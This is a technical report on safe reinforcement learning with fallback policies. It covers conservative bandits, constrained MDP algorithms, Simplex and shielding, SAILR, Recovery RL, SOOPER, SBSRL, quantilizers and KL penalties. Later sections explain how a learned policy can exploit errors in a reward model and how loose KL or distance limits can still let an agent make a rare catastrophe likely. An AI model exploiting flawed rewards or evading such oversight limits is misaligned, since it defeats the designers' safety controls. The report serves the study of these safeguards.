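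These tests measured success at the task. The rule for shrinking h also depends on a performance score, which a rare catastrophe would barely lower. A variant that picks h at random in every episode eventually did about as well. The two variants differ greatly in safety, though, because a random h can be small early in training, which gives an untrained learner control of almost the whole episode. In both variants, the default never takes control back after the handover, whereas schemes such as SOOPER let it return in the middle of a run.

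### Earning the right to explore

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) bases the pace of the handover on the reward earned so far. In its example, a company wants to test new versions of its website, but its total revenue must never fall more than 10% below what the current page would have brought in. More generally, the total expected reward so far must always be at least (1 − α) times what the default would have earned, where α is 0.1 in this example.

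The agent tracks how far its total reward is above this floor. Wu and colleagues call this margin a budget, but this report calls it the reserve to avoid confusion with the safety budget B. Suppose the default earns μ per step. Each default step adds μ to the total and raises the floor by (1 − α)μ, so the reserve grows by αμ. An exploratory step that earns nothing still raises the floor by (1 − α)μ, so the reserve shrinks by that amount. Offsetting one such step therefore takes (1 − α)/α default steps, which is nine when α = 0.1.

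| Reward the agent must keep | Default steps to pay for a step that earns nothing | For a step that earns half the default's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 4 |
| 99% | 99 | 49 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 499 |

These are worst cases. Under a 90% floor, an action that turns out to earn 20% more than the default adds 0.3μ to the reserve, three times as much as a default step, and the larger reserve allows more exploration.

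Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, applies the rule to a standard optimistic learner. At each step it finds the action the learner would take and computes a pessimistic estimate of the reserve after that action. If the estimate is zero or more, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it plays the default.

A naive alternative plays the default until the reserve is large enough to cover everything the learner could later lose. The difference in regret is large. With M alternative actions and T steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for Conservative UCB is

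√(MT) + M/(αμ).

An unconstrained learner already has the √(MT) term, so the safety floor adds M/(αμ). The naive method multiplies √(MT) by 1/(αμ). In the setting that Wu and colleagues simulate, M is 4 and μ is 0.5. With α = 0.1 and a million steps, √(MT) is 2,000 and the extra term is 80, while the naive method gives 40,000. A 99% floor (α = 0.01) raises the extra term to 800. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra term of this order in the worst case, even if the floor applies only at the end.

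*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) later extended the same floor to problems in which the available actions vary from round to round, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) gave a common framework for several kinds of bandit.

Outside bandits, an action also affects which states the agent reaches next. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an action may look acceptable for a single step and still lead to states where the agent can no longer stay above the floor. Returning to the default may not rebuild the reserve immediately, because the default now starts from a worse state than it would have reached on its own.

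The algorithm therefore evaluates whole policies. At the start of each phase, it computes an optimistic policy, then makes a pessimistic estimate of all the reward so far plus the reward from the coming phase. If the total might fall below the floor, the algorithm runs the default for that phase. Observations under the default still improve the agent's model of the environment.

Total regret grows as √T, as it does without the constraint. However, the number of default steps can also grow as √T, whereas in the bandit problem it stays nearly constant. In tasks with fixed-length episodes, the number of default episodes grows only logarithmically.

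Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated stock-ordering problem over 70,000 steps. The best policy earned 0.603 per step and the default earned 0.565, so following the default throughout would have earned about 2,660 less in total. The conservative agent never fell below the floor, and it eventually behaved like the unconstrained agent, which happened sooner when α was larger. The unconstrained agent often fell below the floor in the first 15,000 steps.

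### Why a reward floor does not exclude catastrophe

The proof by Garcelon and colleagues assumes that the environment is ergodic, which rules out traps. If the environment does contain a trap, the floor gives weak protection. For example, a robot could follow its default for 9,000 steps at 1 point each and then destroy itself. A 90% floor requires no more than those 9,000 points until step 10,000, so the robot would still meet the floor for 1,000 steps after its destruction. A pessimistic forecast might have prevented this, but only if it had extended far enough ahead.

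A floor on expected reward is even more permissive. Suppose an agent takes one action that has a 10% chance of destroying it, and otherwise copies the default. Its expected total reward never drops below 90% of the default's, however long it runs. Some catastrophes, such as the robot injuring a bystander, do not reduce the reward at all.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) uses a stricter floor that applies to each episode separately, so the agent cannot offset a bad episode with a reserve accumulated in earlier ones. But because the floor is on expected reward, it still allows a small chance of disaster within an episode.

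In the same paper's bound for an earlier algorithm, the extra regret is proportional to Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)), where Δ is the default's shortfall from the best policy and κ is the loss the designer tolerates. With Δ = 1, tightening κ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies this term by about 18. A nearly optimal default keeps the extra regret small but leaves little to gain from learning.

### Proving a limit on cost before departing

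*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a CMDP's limit on cost instead of the reward floor. The default policy's slack is the safety budget B minus the policy's expected cost per episode.

Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the estimated cost of every action. The penalty is proportional to 1/√n for an action the agent has observed n times in a given state. Early on, the penalties are so large that every policy, even the default, appears to exceed the budget B, and the agent falls back on the default. It keeps playing the default until the default's penalised cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and B. With a budget of 20 and a default that costs 15, the midpoint is 17.5. From then on, policies close to the default also have penalised costs within the budget, and the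 agent plays whichever policy within the budget has the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

The length of the default phase depends on the slack. If the estimation error after n default episodes is c/√n, and this must be at most half the slack, then n must be at least 4c²/slack². Reducing the slack from 1 to 0.5 makes the default phase four times as long.

With high probability, the agent keeps its expected cost within B in every episode. Leaving out logarithms and a term that does not grow with K, its regret after K episodes is at most of order

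(H³/slack) × √(S³AK),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. Comparable algorithms that may exceed the budget while learning have H² in place of H³/slack, so the guarantee multiplies the regret bound by H/slack. With 100 steps per episode and a slack of 5, that is a factor of 20. Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for designers who know that a safe policy exists but do not have one. Its regret bound has the same leading term, but it exceeds the budget in early episodes, by a total that stays bounded. In this comparison, having a default improves safety without improving the bound on reward.

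In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept to the default for very long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, runs the default for a set number of initial episodes and then explores more aggressively. Its estimates are optimistic for the environment's behavior as well as for rewards, but still pessimistic for cost. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of √S and shortens the default phase. The table applies the two papers' formulas to DOPE's test problems, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the streaming task, a wireless station tries to keep a video playing while limiting its use of a fast connection.

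| Test problem | Default episodes, OptPess-LP | Default episodes, DOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Three states, two actions, six steps | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Video streaming: 21 states, two actions, ten steps | 46 million | 550,000 |

The figures only roughly indicate the actual durations, but they show how quickly the amount of evidence needed grows, even in tiny problems. In the experiments, DOPE never exceeded the cost limit, and its regret levelled off much sooner than OptPess-LP's. An algorithm without the safety requirement had lower regret on the streaming task but repeatedly exceeded the limit.

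The bounds are better with a very cautious default, because it leaves more slack. But in the experiments by Bura and colleagues, somewhat less cautious defaults led to lower regret, probably because they collect more reward while the agent waits. The difference was modest, so a designer who is unsure should probably choose the more cautious default.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DOPE+, a refined version of DOPE whose regret bound is smaller by a factor of √H, or about 5.5 for the 30-step episodes in the paper's experiment. DOPE+ also had lower regret than DOPE in a comparison over 200,000 episodes.

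All of these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for a robot with a camera. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) remove this dependence in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* for problems in which rewards, costs and transitions are linear functions of d known features. Their agent plays the default only while its uncertainty about the default's cost is more than half the slack. They prove that the number of episodes in which it plays the default grows only logarithmically with K, and that with high probability every episode respects the limit. The regret bound is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/slack, plus a term in 1/slack². Their method is the first for this class of problems to combine sublinear regret, safety in every episode and a practical amount of computation.

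Some of the loss in reward appears unavoidable. Kitamura and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound of order 1/slack² on worst-case regret, which holds even in bandits. Nobody has settled whether the factor of 1/slack on the √K term is also necessary.

The slack is a serious obstacle when the aim is to avoid catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the designer sets B at 0.001 per episode. The agent may then cause an expected ten catastrophes over 10,000 episodes without exceeding the limit. The slack also cannot exceed 0.001, so DOPE's formula gives a default phase of at least 23 billion episodes for the three-state problem. A sharper analysis of rare events could shorten this considerably, since testing one fixed policy to this standard takes only about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe. But the agent would have to repeat the test for each policy that differs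 enough from the last.

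## When should the default take over during a run?

DOPE and similar algorithms choose a policy before each episode begins and follow it until the episode ends. A switching rule can also test each action during the run, so that the learned policy chooses most actions and the default takes over only at dangerous moments. The test has to trigger while the default can still prevent harm, but if it triggers too often, the learned policy gets no experience in the situations where the default keeps replacing it.

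### Simplex and shielding

Engineers used this arrangement long before it reached reinforcement learning. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a complex experimental controller runs the system while a simple, proven one stands by. A monitor repeatedly checks the system's state and switches to the proven controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Engineers must know this region in advance, but they don't have to prove anything about the experimental controller, so they can upgrade it freely or replace it with a neural network.

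Shielding starts from a formal model instead. The designer writes the safety rule in a logical language and lists every state that could follow each action. A program then works out which actions could make a violation unavoidable, and a checker called a shield blocks those actions during the run.

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, an open valve adds at most 10 litres per step, and water keeps flowing for one step after the command to close. Leaving the valve open for another step could then add 20 litres before the flow stops, so the shield forbids it above 80 litres. If the model is right, the tank can never overflow. But if the valve usually adds only 2 litres per step, the water usually stops at about 83 litres, leaving about a sixth of the tank empty because the limit is based on the worst case.

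Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recovery RL* that methods of this kind need either approximate knowledge of how the system behaves or precise knowledge of the constraints. Both are hard to obtain when a robot's only sensor is a camera, so later methods estimate the danger of an action from data.

### Comparing each action with the default's

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents an algorithm called SAILR. The designer specifies which states are unsafe, and a run that enters one earns nothing from then on. For any action, SAILR estimates the risk of ending up in an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and the default controls the rest of the run. It then subtracts the risk if the default takes over immediately. If the difference exceeds a threshold η, the default takes over.

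Suppose η is 3 percentage points. On a dry bend, the learned policy proposes an action with a 6% risk, while the default's risk is 2%. The 4-point difference exceeds η, so the default takes over. On a patch of ice, the proposed action has a 41% risk and the default's is 40%. The difference is only 1 point, so the learned policy keeps control. A rule that limited total risk to 5% would switch to the default on the ice too, even though this would barely reduce the risk. Wagener and colleagues consider such rules overly conservative because they stop the agent from exploring in states where the default wouldn't help.

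When the default takes over, SAILR trains the learned policy as if the run had ended there with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a takeover is worse than any other outcome of a single step. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from these shortened runs, with no separate safety constraint. The learned policy learns to avoid takeovers, and the designer can eventually remove the default. This is useful when the default depends on something available only during training, such as slow, computationally intensive planning.

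This method works only if every blocked action has an allowed alternative in the same state. Without one, the agent may learn to collect plenty of reward, enter a state with no allowed action and accept the penalty. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights, and a simple rule triggered the default whenever the predicted height left a slightly narrower range. The runner never violated the limit during training, but it was consistently unsafe afterward without the default. Wagener and colleagues think the likely reason is that the rule sometimes left no allowed action. A version that planned several steps ahead was consistently safe after training.

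SAILR's guarantee on reward compares the learned policy with any other policy, including the best one:

reward shortfall ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here P is the probability that the other policy would trigger the default, with later triggers counting for less, and ε measures how far training fell short of the best result available in the shortened runs. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy would trigger the default with probability 1%, the first term is 2 points. At 10% it is 20 points, and at 50% it is 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. More training reduces ε but not the first term, because the agent never experiences what the best policy would have done after the takeover. A better risk estimate can reduce the first term, but Wendl and colleagues observe that the SAILR paper gives no conditions under which these takeovers would eventually stop.

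The safety guarantee is sensitive to the threshold. If the risk estimates are exact, the learned policy's risk after training is at most the default's plus η/(1 − γ) + ε. With γ = 0.99, raising η from 0 to 0.001 can add as much as 10 percentage points of risk, because small differences can accumulate over about 100 steps. At η = 0.01, the bound no longer rules out a policy that always fails.

Discounting also understates the risk of late failures. A failure at step t is weighted by γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 an agent certain to crash at step 460 has a measured risk of just under 1%. A discount factor closer to 1 would correct this but loosen both bounds.

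In the experiments, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than three methods that learn under a cost constraint. On the half-cheetah, the difference was orders of magnitude, and SAILR's final policies earned about as much reward as those of Constrained Policy Optimization, one of the three. The experiments used a stricter measure of danger than the theory requires, one that increased as the robot approached an unsafe state. The results therefore show that the method can work with a cautious test, but they are weaker evidence that it works with a looser one.

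### Learning the fallback as well

With SAILR, someone still has to supply the default. In Recovery RL, the robot learns its default, called the recovery policy, from recorded data before it begins the task, along with an estimate of risk. The data must include violations so that the robot can learn what leads to them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these on purpose, for example by steering a simulated robot into the nearest wall. The recovery policy is trained only to reduce the estimated risk, and it takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Both policies and the risk estimate continue to improve during the task.

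A takeover creates a problem for training, because the learned policy proposed one action and the robot performed another. Recovery RL records the outcome under the proposed action, so the policy learns where its proposals lead when the default overrides them. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this step, the robot rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations, after adding one to each count. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot, which had to guide its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, it was 3 times as high. The robot test included only two competing methods, one of which ignored safety, and three runs of each. They give no formal guarantee for Recovery RL.

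The violations that remained had different causes on different tasks. The table lists the settings the experimenters chose and the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control. Recovery RL discounts future violations steeply, so a violation that is certain to happen in k steps has a risk score equal to the discount factor to the power k. The fourth column shows how much warning an accurate estimate would therefore give. Every recovery policy in the table plans with a learned model, except the surgical robot's.

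| Task | Discount factor for risk | Threshold | Warning before a certain violation | Violations during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 86% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps | 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 0.60 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

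In the maze and the simpler lifting task, the robot nearly always detected the danger but failed to escape it. The recovery policy may have been poor, or the robot may have detected the danger too late; the figures don't show which. On the surgical robot, the risk estimate missed every violation, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the alarm could call in a human supervisor instead. The alarm would then have to come much earlier than two steps before a collision, since a person takes a second or more to respond.

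The need for recorded violations is a more serious limit. The surgical robot learned from 6,000 recorded steps, of which 649 were violations. These did little harm because the robot only bumped into a plastic obstacle. Designers can't collect fatal crashes this way, so they would have to use near misses or a simulator, which may not match the real danger. The amount of data may be less of a problem, as performance on the lifting task was still good with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000.

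### False alarms and late takeovers

Raising the threshold makes unnecessary takeovers rarer and delays the necessary ones. One of Recovery RL's navigation tasks used a discount factor of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, and the table shows the effect other thresholds would have had with the same discount factor. The last column is based on the assumption that the default needs five steps to stop the robot, so it can prevent a collision only if it takes over at least five steps beforehand.

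| Threshold | Warning before a certain collision | Chance of a collision five steps away that triggers a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 steps | Above 15% |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | Above 31% |
| 0.2 | 7 steps | Above 61% |
| 0.3 | 5 steps | Above 92% |
| 0.5 | 3 steps | None; always too late |

At a threshold of 0.05, the default takes over when the chance of a collision is just above 15%, and about 85% of these borderline takeovers are unnecessary. At 0.3, nearly all borderline takeovers are necessary, but the learned policy keeps control when it has a 90% chance of crashing. At 0.5, the default takes over two steps too late even when a collision is certain.

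The right compromise depends on how much reward a takeover loses compared with a collision. If a takeover reduces reward by 1 point and a collision by 20, the default should take over whenever the chance of a collision is above 5%. For a collision five steps away, that means a threshold of 0.016. If the collision is catastrophic and loses 10,000 points, a 0.01% chance is enough to justify a takeover, and the threshold falls to about 0.00003. A neural network trained on a few hundred violations is unlikely to estimate risk that finely, so the designer has to accept many false alarms or use a cruder test, such as a minimum distance from obstacles.

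Recovery RL performed fairly consistently on the lifting task over a range of thresholds, but those thresholds were much too high for a task where failure would be catastrophic.

### Keeping a running total of cost

A risk threshold takes into account only what might happen later in the run. SOOPER also counts the safety cost already accumulated, and it switches to the default while enough of the safety budget B remains for the default to finish the run.

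SOOPER learns a model of the environment that predicts the next state for each state and action, with a margin of error. Every model whose predictions stay within the margins counts as plausible. For example, a model of a car might predict that the car needs 12 metres to stop, give or take 3, so plausible stopping distances run from 9 to 15 metres. After each episode, SOOPER updates the margins and discards the models whose predictions now fall outside them.

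The pessimistic future cost of an action is the cost expected under the worst plausible model if the agent takes that action once and then follows the default. Searching all the models for the worst one is impractical, so SOOPER simulates the central prediction and adds a penalty at each step proportional to the model's uncertainty there. Wendl and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, this estimate is at least as high as the true worst case.

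The learned policy may act only if

cost so far + pessimistic future cost < B.

The default takes over when the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the proposed action's future cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, the run has cost 6 so far, and all costs are discounted to the start of the run. If the learned policy proposes an action with a pessimistic future cost of 3, the total is 9 and the agent takes that action. If the pessimistic future cost is 5, the total is 11 and the default takes over. That second action would have been allowed earlier in the run, when the cost so far was 4.

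SOOPER repeats the test at every step, so the learned policy can regain control once the default has brought the robot somewhere safer. The learned policy can also enter situations that the default would always avoid, as long as the default could still get out of them within the budget.

The learned policy trains in simulation, using the model, so it can try unsafe actions without causing harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the test would trigger a switch to the default. The learned policy then receives a final reward equal to what the default would earn from that point under the least favourable plausible model.

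Suppose a shortcut earns 20 points before it triggers the default, which would earn at least 15 more. The shortcut is then worth 35. If a longer route earns 45 without triggering the default, the agent learns to take it. But if the longer route earned only 30, the agent would take the shortcut and let the default finish. SAILR can't make this distinction, because its penalty for a takeover is always −1, however good the default is.

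Simulated runs also include a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states narrows the margins of error, which lowers the pessimistic costs and lets the learned policy act in more states.

### What SOOPER guarantees

Under certain assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget B in every episode of training. Under the same assumptions, they prove that regret, measured against the best policy that meets the budget, is sublinear in the number of episodes.

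| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Resets | Each episode starts afresh from the same range of starting states |
| A safe default | Its expected cost is within B in every model that is plausible at the outset, and its expected cost from other states is also limited |
| Calibrated models | With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment lies within the margins of error in every episode |
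| Known smoothness | The designer knows how sharply the next state, reward and cost can change after a small change in state or action, and has a bound on how complicated the environment's behaviour is |
| Simple noise | Random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve of fixed width |
| Slack (for the regret theorem) | The best policy's expected cost is strictly below B, though it may be arbitrarily close |

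The main proofs also take the reward and cost functions as known, and an extension covers agents that have to learn them.

The safety theorem relies on each approved action leaving the default enough budget to finish the run. When outcomes are random, however, the agent can obey the rule throughout and still exceed the budget on average. Suppose B is 10 and an action leads with equal probability to a state from which the default would incur a cost of 5 or to one from which it would incur a cost of 13. The average is 9, so the action passes the test. After the bad outcome, the default takes over and the run's total cost is 13. After the good outcome, there is unused budget, so the test lets the learned policy use almost all of it, and the total cost is nearly 10. The average total cost is therefore about 11.5.

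The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition, for instance that chance has little effect on the default's remaining cost. That may be roughly true of a well-engineered robot. A designer who is unsure could set the test's limit somewhat below B, but the default would then take over more often.

The regret bound after N episodes is of order

Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the environment from that many episodes. For smooth environments Γ grows very slowly. Even so, the bound implies that the average shortfall disappears only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. If Γ stayed at 10, the first factor would be about 3,200, and the bound on the average shortfall per episode would fall below 1 only after 10 million episodes, leaving out constants. The theorem shows that learning eventually succeeds, but the experiments are a much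 better guide to how long it takes.

The bound improves on SAILR's because it covers reward during training, whereas SAILR's covers only the final policy. The default's interventions should also decline, because the pessimistic cost estimates fall towards the true costs as the model improves, so a policy that really is safe triggers the default less often.

### SOOPER's results

The practical version of SOOPER uses a group of neural networks as its model and treats their disagreement as the margin of error. Wendl and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks in which the default had been trained under slightly wrong physics. They compared it with SAILR and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard CMDP methods that do not guarantee safety during learning. All four methods started from the same default, and each test was run five times.

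SOOPER was the only method to stay within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, its final reward matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also stayed within the budget. It also stayed within the budget on a pole-balancing task with only small greyscale images as input, and on a navigation task where the default had learned from 2 million recorded steps.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with the controller acting 60 times a second. The default policy came from a simulator. By the end of training, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as the default, and its average cost over five repetitions stayed within the budget throughout training. This suggests that a good default need not limit reward permanently.

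Other experiments tested parts of the algorithm separately. When simulated runs no longer ended at a takeover, the agent got no signal that it was relying on the default, and on two tasks it continued to incur high costs. When runs did end at a takeover, takeovers became rarer over training. On a navigation task, three defaults with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal final performance, so a cautious default reduced the agent's reward somewhat early on but did not limit what it could eventually learn.

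A default trained on a similar task helps the agent find reward as well as avoid harm. In a version of the navigation task with a goal half the usual size, an agent that fell back on a policy trained for the larger goal learned faster than one that fell back on braking, although both stayed within the budget. Agents that had to learn the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback.

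These results are about average cost. In the simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues usually averaged 128 runs for each estimate. By the 3/n rule, 128 runs without a catastrophe would rule out only catastrophe rates above about 2.3% per run. The worst outcome for the race car was hitting a tyre.

### Checking the policy against sampled models

Adding a penalty for uncertainty at every step can raise the estimated cost far above what any plausible model would give. In SOOPER's theorem, the penalty is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99, and also increases with the number of state variables. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that such penalties are often too conservative and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning.

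Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number of models at random from those consistent with prior knowledge. Before each episode, it searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is within the budget in every sampled model. If the budget is 10, a policy with predicted costs of 7, 8 and 9.5 in three models passes. If the third cost were 11, the policy would fail, even though the average would be below 9. SBSRL adjusts the sampled models to fit new data, so more policies pass over time.

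SBSRL does all its checking before the run and doesn't hand control to a default during it. This avoids unnecessary takeovers but leaves no fallback if the run starts to go wrong in a way that none of the models predicted.

SBSRL still needs substantial prior knowledge. The designer has to supply an initial model and a bound on its error, and at least one policy must stay below the budget by a fixed margin in every environment within that bound. SOOPER has a similar requirement, but it must also be given the safe policy and run it on demand. SBSRL's designer could get this knowledge from a simulator or recorded data. Without it, SBSRL might have no policy that it could safely try first.

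Given this knowledge and assumptions about smoothness and noise similar to SOOPER's, Vignola and colleagues prove that with high probability every episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget. The proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, and the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. If a random model has a 20% chance of being close enough in any one variable, its chance of being close enough in all four of four variables is 0.2^4, or 0.16%, and the designer needs about 1,900 samples to be 95% sure of including a good one. With seven variables, the designer needs about 234,000.

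The algorithm also holds back part of the budget to cover the remaining error, and this reserve grows with the square of the run's length. Doubling a run's length therefore requires a reserve four times as large, or models four times as accurate. More accurate models require more samples, so a designer with limited computing power has to keep a larger reserve and give up some reward.

In practice, far fewer samples were enough. Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with 30 samples on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. It stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks.

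SBSRL explores by requiring each policy to visit states whose uncertainty adds up to at least a set amount. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does this, the requirement doesn't lower the predicted reward. On the pendulum task, SBSRL reached good performance sooner than ActSafe, an earlier algorithm that spent its first three or five episodes only on exploration. The agent stops exploring when no safe policy can meet the requirement any longer. Vignola and colleagues prove that the final policy is then within a chosen distance of the best policy the agent can reach through a series of safe changes. Halving that distance takes at least four times as many episodes.

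The qualification about safe changes matters when the best route for a robot lies beyond a group of policies that are all unsafe. SBSRL then never finds that route, and the theorem leaves out the lost reward.

They also tested a neural-network version, which the theorems do not cover, on a race car with a set-up like the one in SOOPER's test. This version used only five models and first needed 25,000 steps of supervised real driving under a safe but mediocre policy, about seven minutes at 60 steps a second. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. The cost was the energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the budget of 15 allowed for light contact. SBSRL improved on the initial policy's reward and stayed within the budget, while a version that used the average of the five models' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

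## Can a penalty for departing from the default replace switching?

SBSRL does not need a default that can take over, but it has to check each policy against many models of the environment. Designers can also avoid switching by letting the learned policy act throughout and limiting how far its behaviour may depart from the default's. The default is then used only for comparison. Chatbot developers often use such a limit, with an earlier version of the same language model as the default. This approach requires no alarm or handover, but it reduces reward whenever the best action is one that the default would rarely take.

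### Sampling from the best of what the default would do

The easiest version to analyse is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer sorts the default's possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the default is equally likely to pick any of 1,000 delivery routes and q is 1%, the quantilizer is equally likely to pick any of the ten routes with the highest expected reward.

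Each of those ten routes had a probability of 0.1% under the default and now has 10%, which is 100 times as much. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its harm, and harm is never negative. Therefore

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the default.

If the default has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. It reaches that limit only if every catastrophic action is in the top 1%, which could happen if a flaw in the reward function scores those actions too highly. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't describe the catastrophe.

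Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same limit on harm earns more expected reward. The limit caps each action's probability at 1/q times its probability under the default, so the agent does best by giving the highest-reward actions as much probability as the cap allows. The table shows the resulting trade-off if the rewards of the default's actions follow a bell curve.

| Fraction q | Average reward, in standard deviations above the default's | Highest chance of a catastrophe that is one in a million under the default |
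|---|---|---|
| 100% (copying the default) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4.95 | No limit |

Each tenfold increase in permitted risk adds less reward than the one before, so a designer who cares about catastrophe has little reason to choose a very small q.

The guarantee is useful only if the default's expected harm is small. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. A trader's large losses may be acceptable because equally large gains offset them, but a quantilizer could multiply the losses by 100 without keeping the gains.

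The other weakness Taylor identified concerns repeated decisions. Suppose a robot falls down a lift shaft only if it takes three particular actions in a row. If the default takes each with probability 1%, the chance of a fall is one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1% that decides one action at a time may take each of the three with certainty. If it chooses the whole plan at once, the chance of a fall is at most one in 10,000, but the 1% limit then applies to all its improvements together. A quantilizer based on random pressing needs a q of about one in a million to reliably open the lock that needs 20 correct button presses. The bound then gives no protection against a catastrophe that has a one-in-a-million chance under the default.

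### Putting a price on departures

Most practical systems measure departures by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For a learned policy π and a default D it is

KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/D(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a and the unit is the nat. If the default chooses between two actions at random and the learned policy picks the first one 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02 nats. Divergences at successive steps add up, so 100 such choices come to 2 nats.

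The agent then maximises its expected reward minus λ × KL(π‖D), where the designer chooses the weight λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers of language models include this penalty because the policy may otherwise exploit errors in the reward, which usually comes from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer.

One important advantage of the KL divergence is that it is infinite for any policy that might take an action the default never takes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to prefer it to total variation distance, which measures how much probability the agent has moved from some actions to others. A 1% limit on that distance would let the agent give a 1% probability to an action the default never takes. The agent would also use that 1% in the worst possible way, because it gains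 most by moving probability to whichever action the flawed reward function rates highest.

For actions that are merely rare, however, the KL divergence can be small. If an event has probability p under the default, making it certain adds ln(1/p) nats, provided that the agent otherwise behaves as the default would when the event happens. For a one-in-a-million event, this is about 13.8 nats. The agent that chose 60–40 instead of 50–50 accumulates that much in about 690 steps. A total allowance of 14 nats is therefore moderate for a long run, but it is enough for the agent to make a one-in-a-million catastrophe certain.

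A penalty with a fixed weight λ has the same weakness. The policy that maximises the penalised reward takes each action a with probability proportional to D(a) × e^(r(a)/λ), where D(a) is the default's probability of taking the action and r(a) is the action's reward. If the default takes an action once in a million times and that action's reward is 14λ higher than that of every alternative, the agent takes it about 55% of the time.

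A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the default. A KL limit of 4.6 nats therefore permits it, but also permits much more dangerous policies, because the limit restricts the average of the logarithm of π(a)/D(a) and not its maximum. The chi-squared divergence, Σ π(a)²/D(a) − 1, penalises large ratios more heavily. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes that Huang and colleagues proved guarantees for the chi-squared divergence that a KL penalty cannot give. The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to permit any quantilizer with q = 1%.

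| Limit on the agent | Highest chance of an event that is one in a million under the default |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely as under the default | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |

A designer could respond by making the KL penalty stronger, but this reduces the reward the agent can earn. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that for the agent to come within ε of the best possible reward, the penalty's weight must shrink in proportion to ε. A penalty that weak also permits large departures from the default, including ones that make the best responses exponentially less likely before the penalty pulls the policy back.

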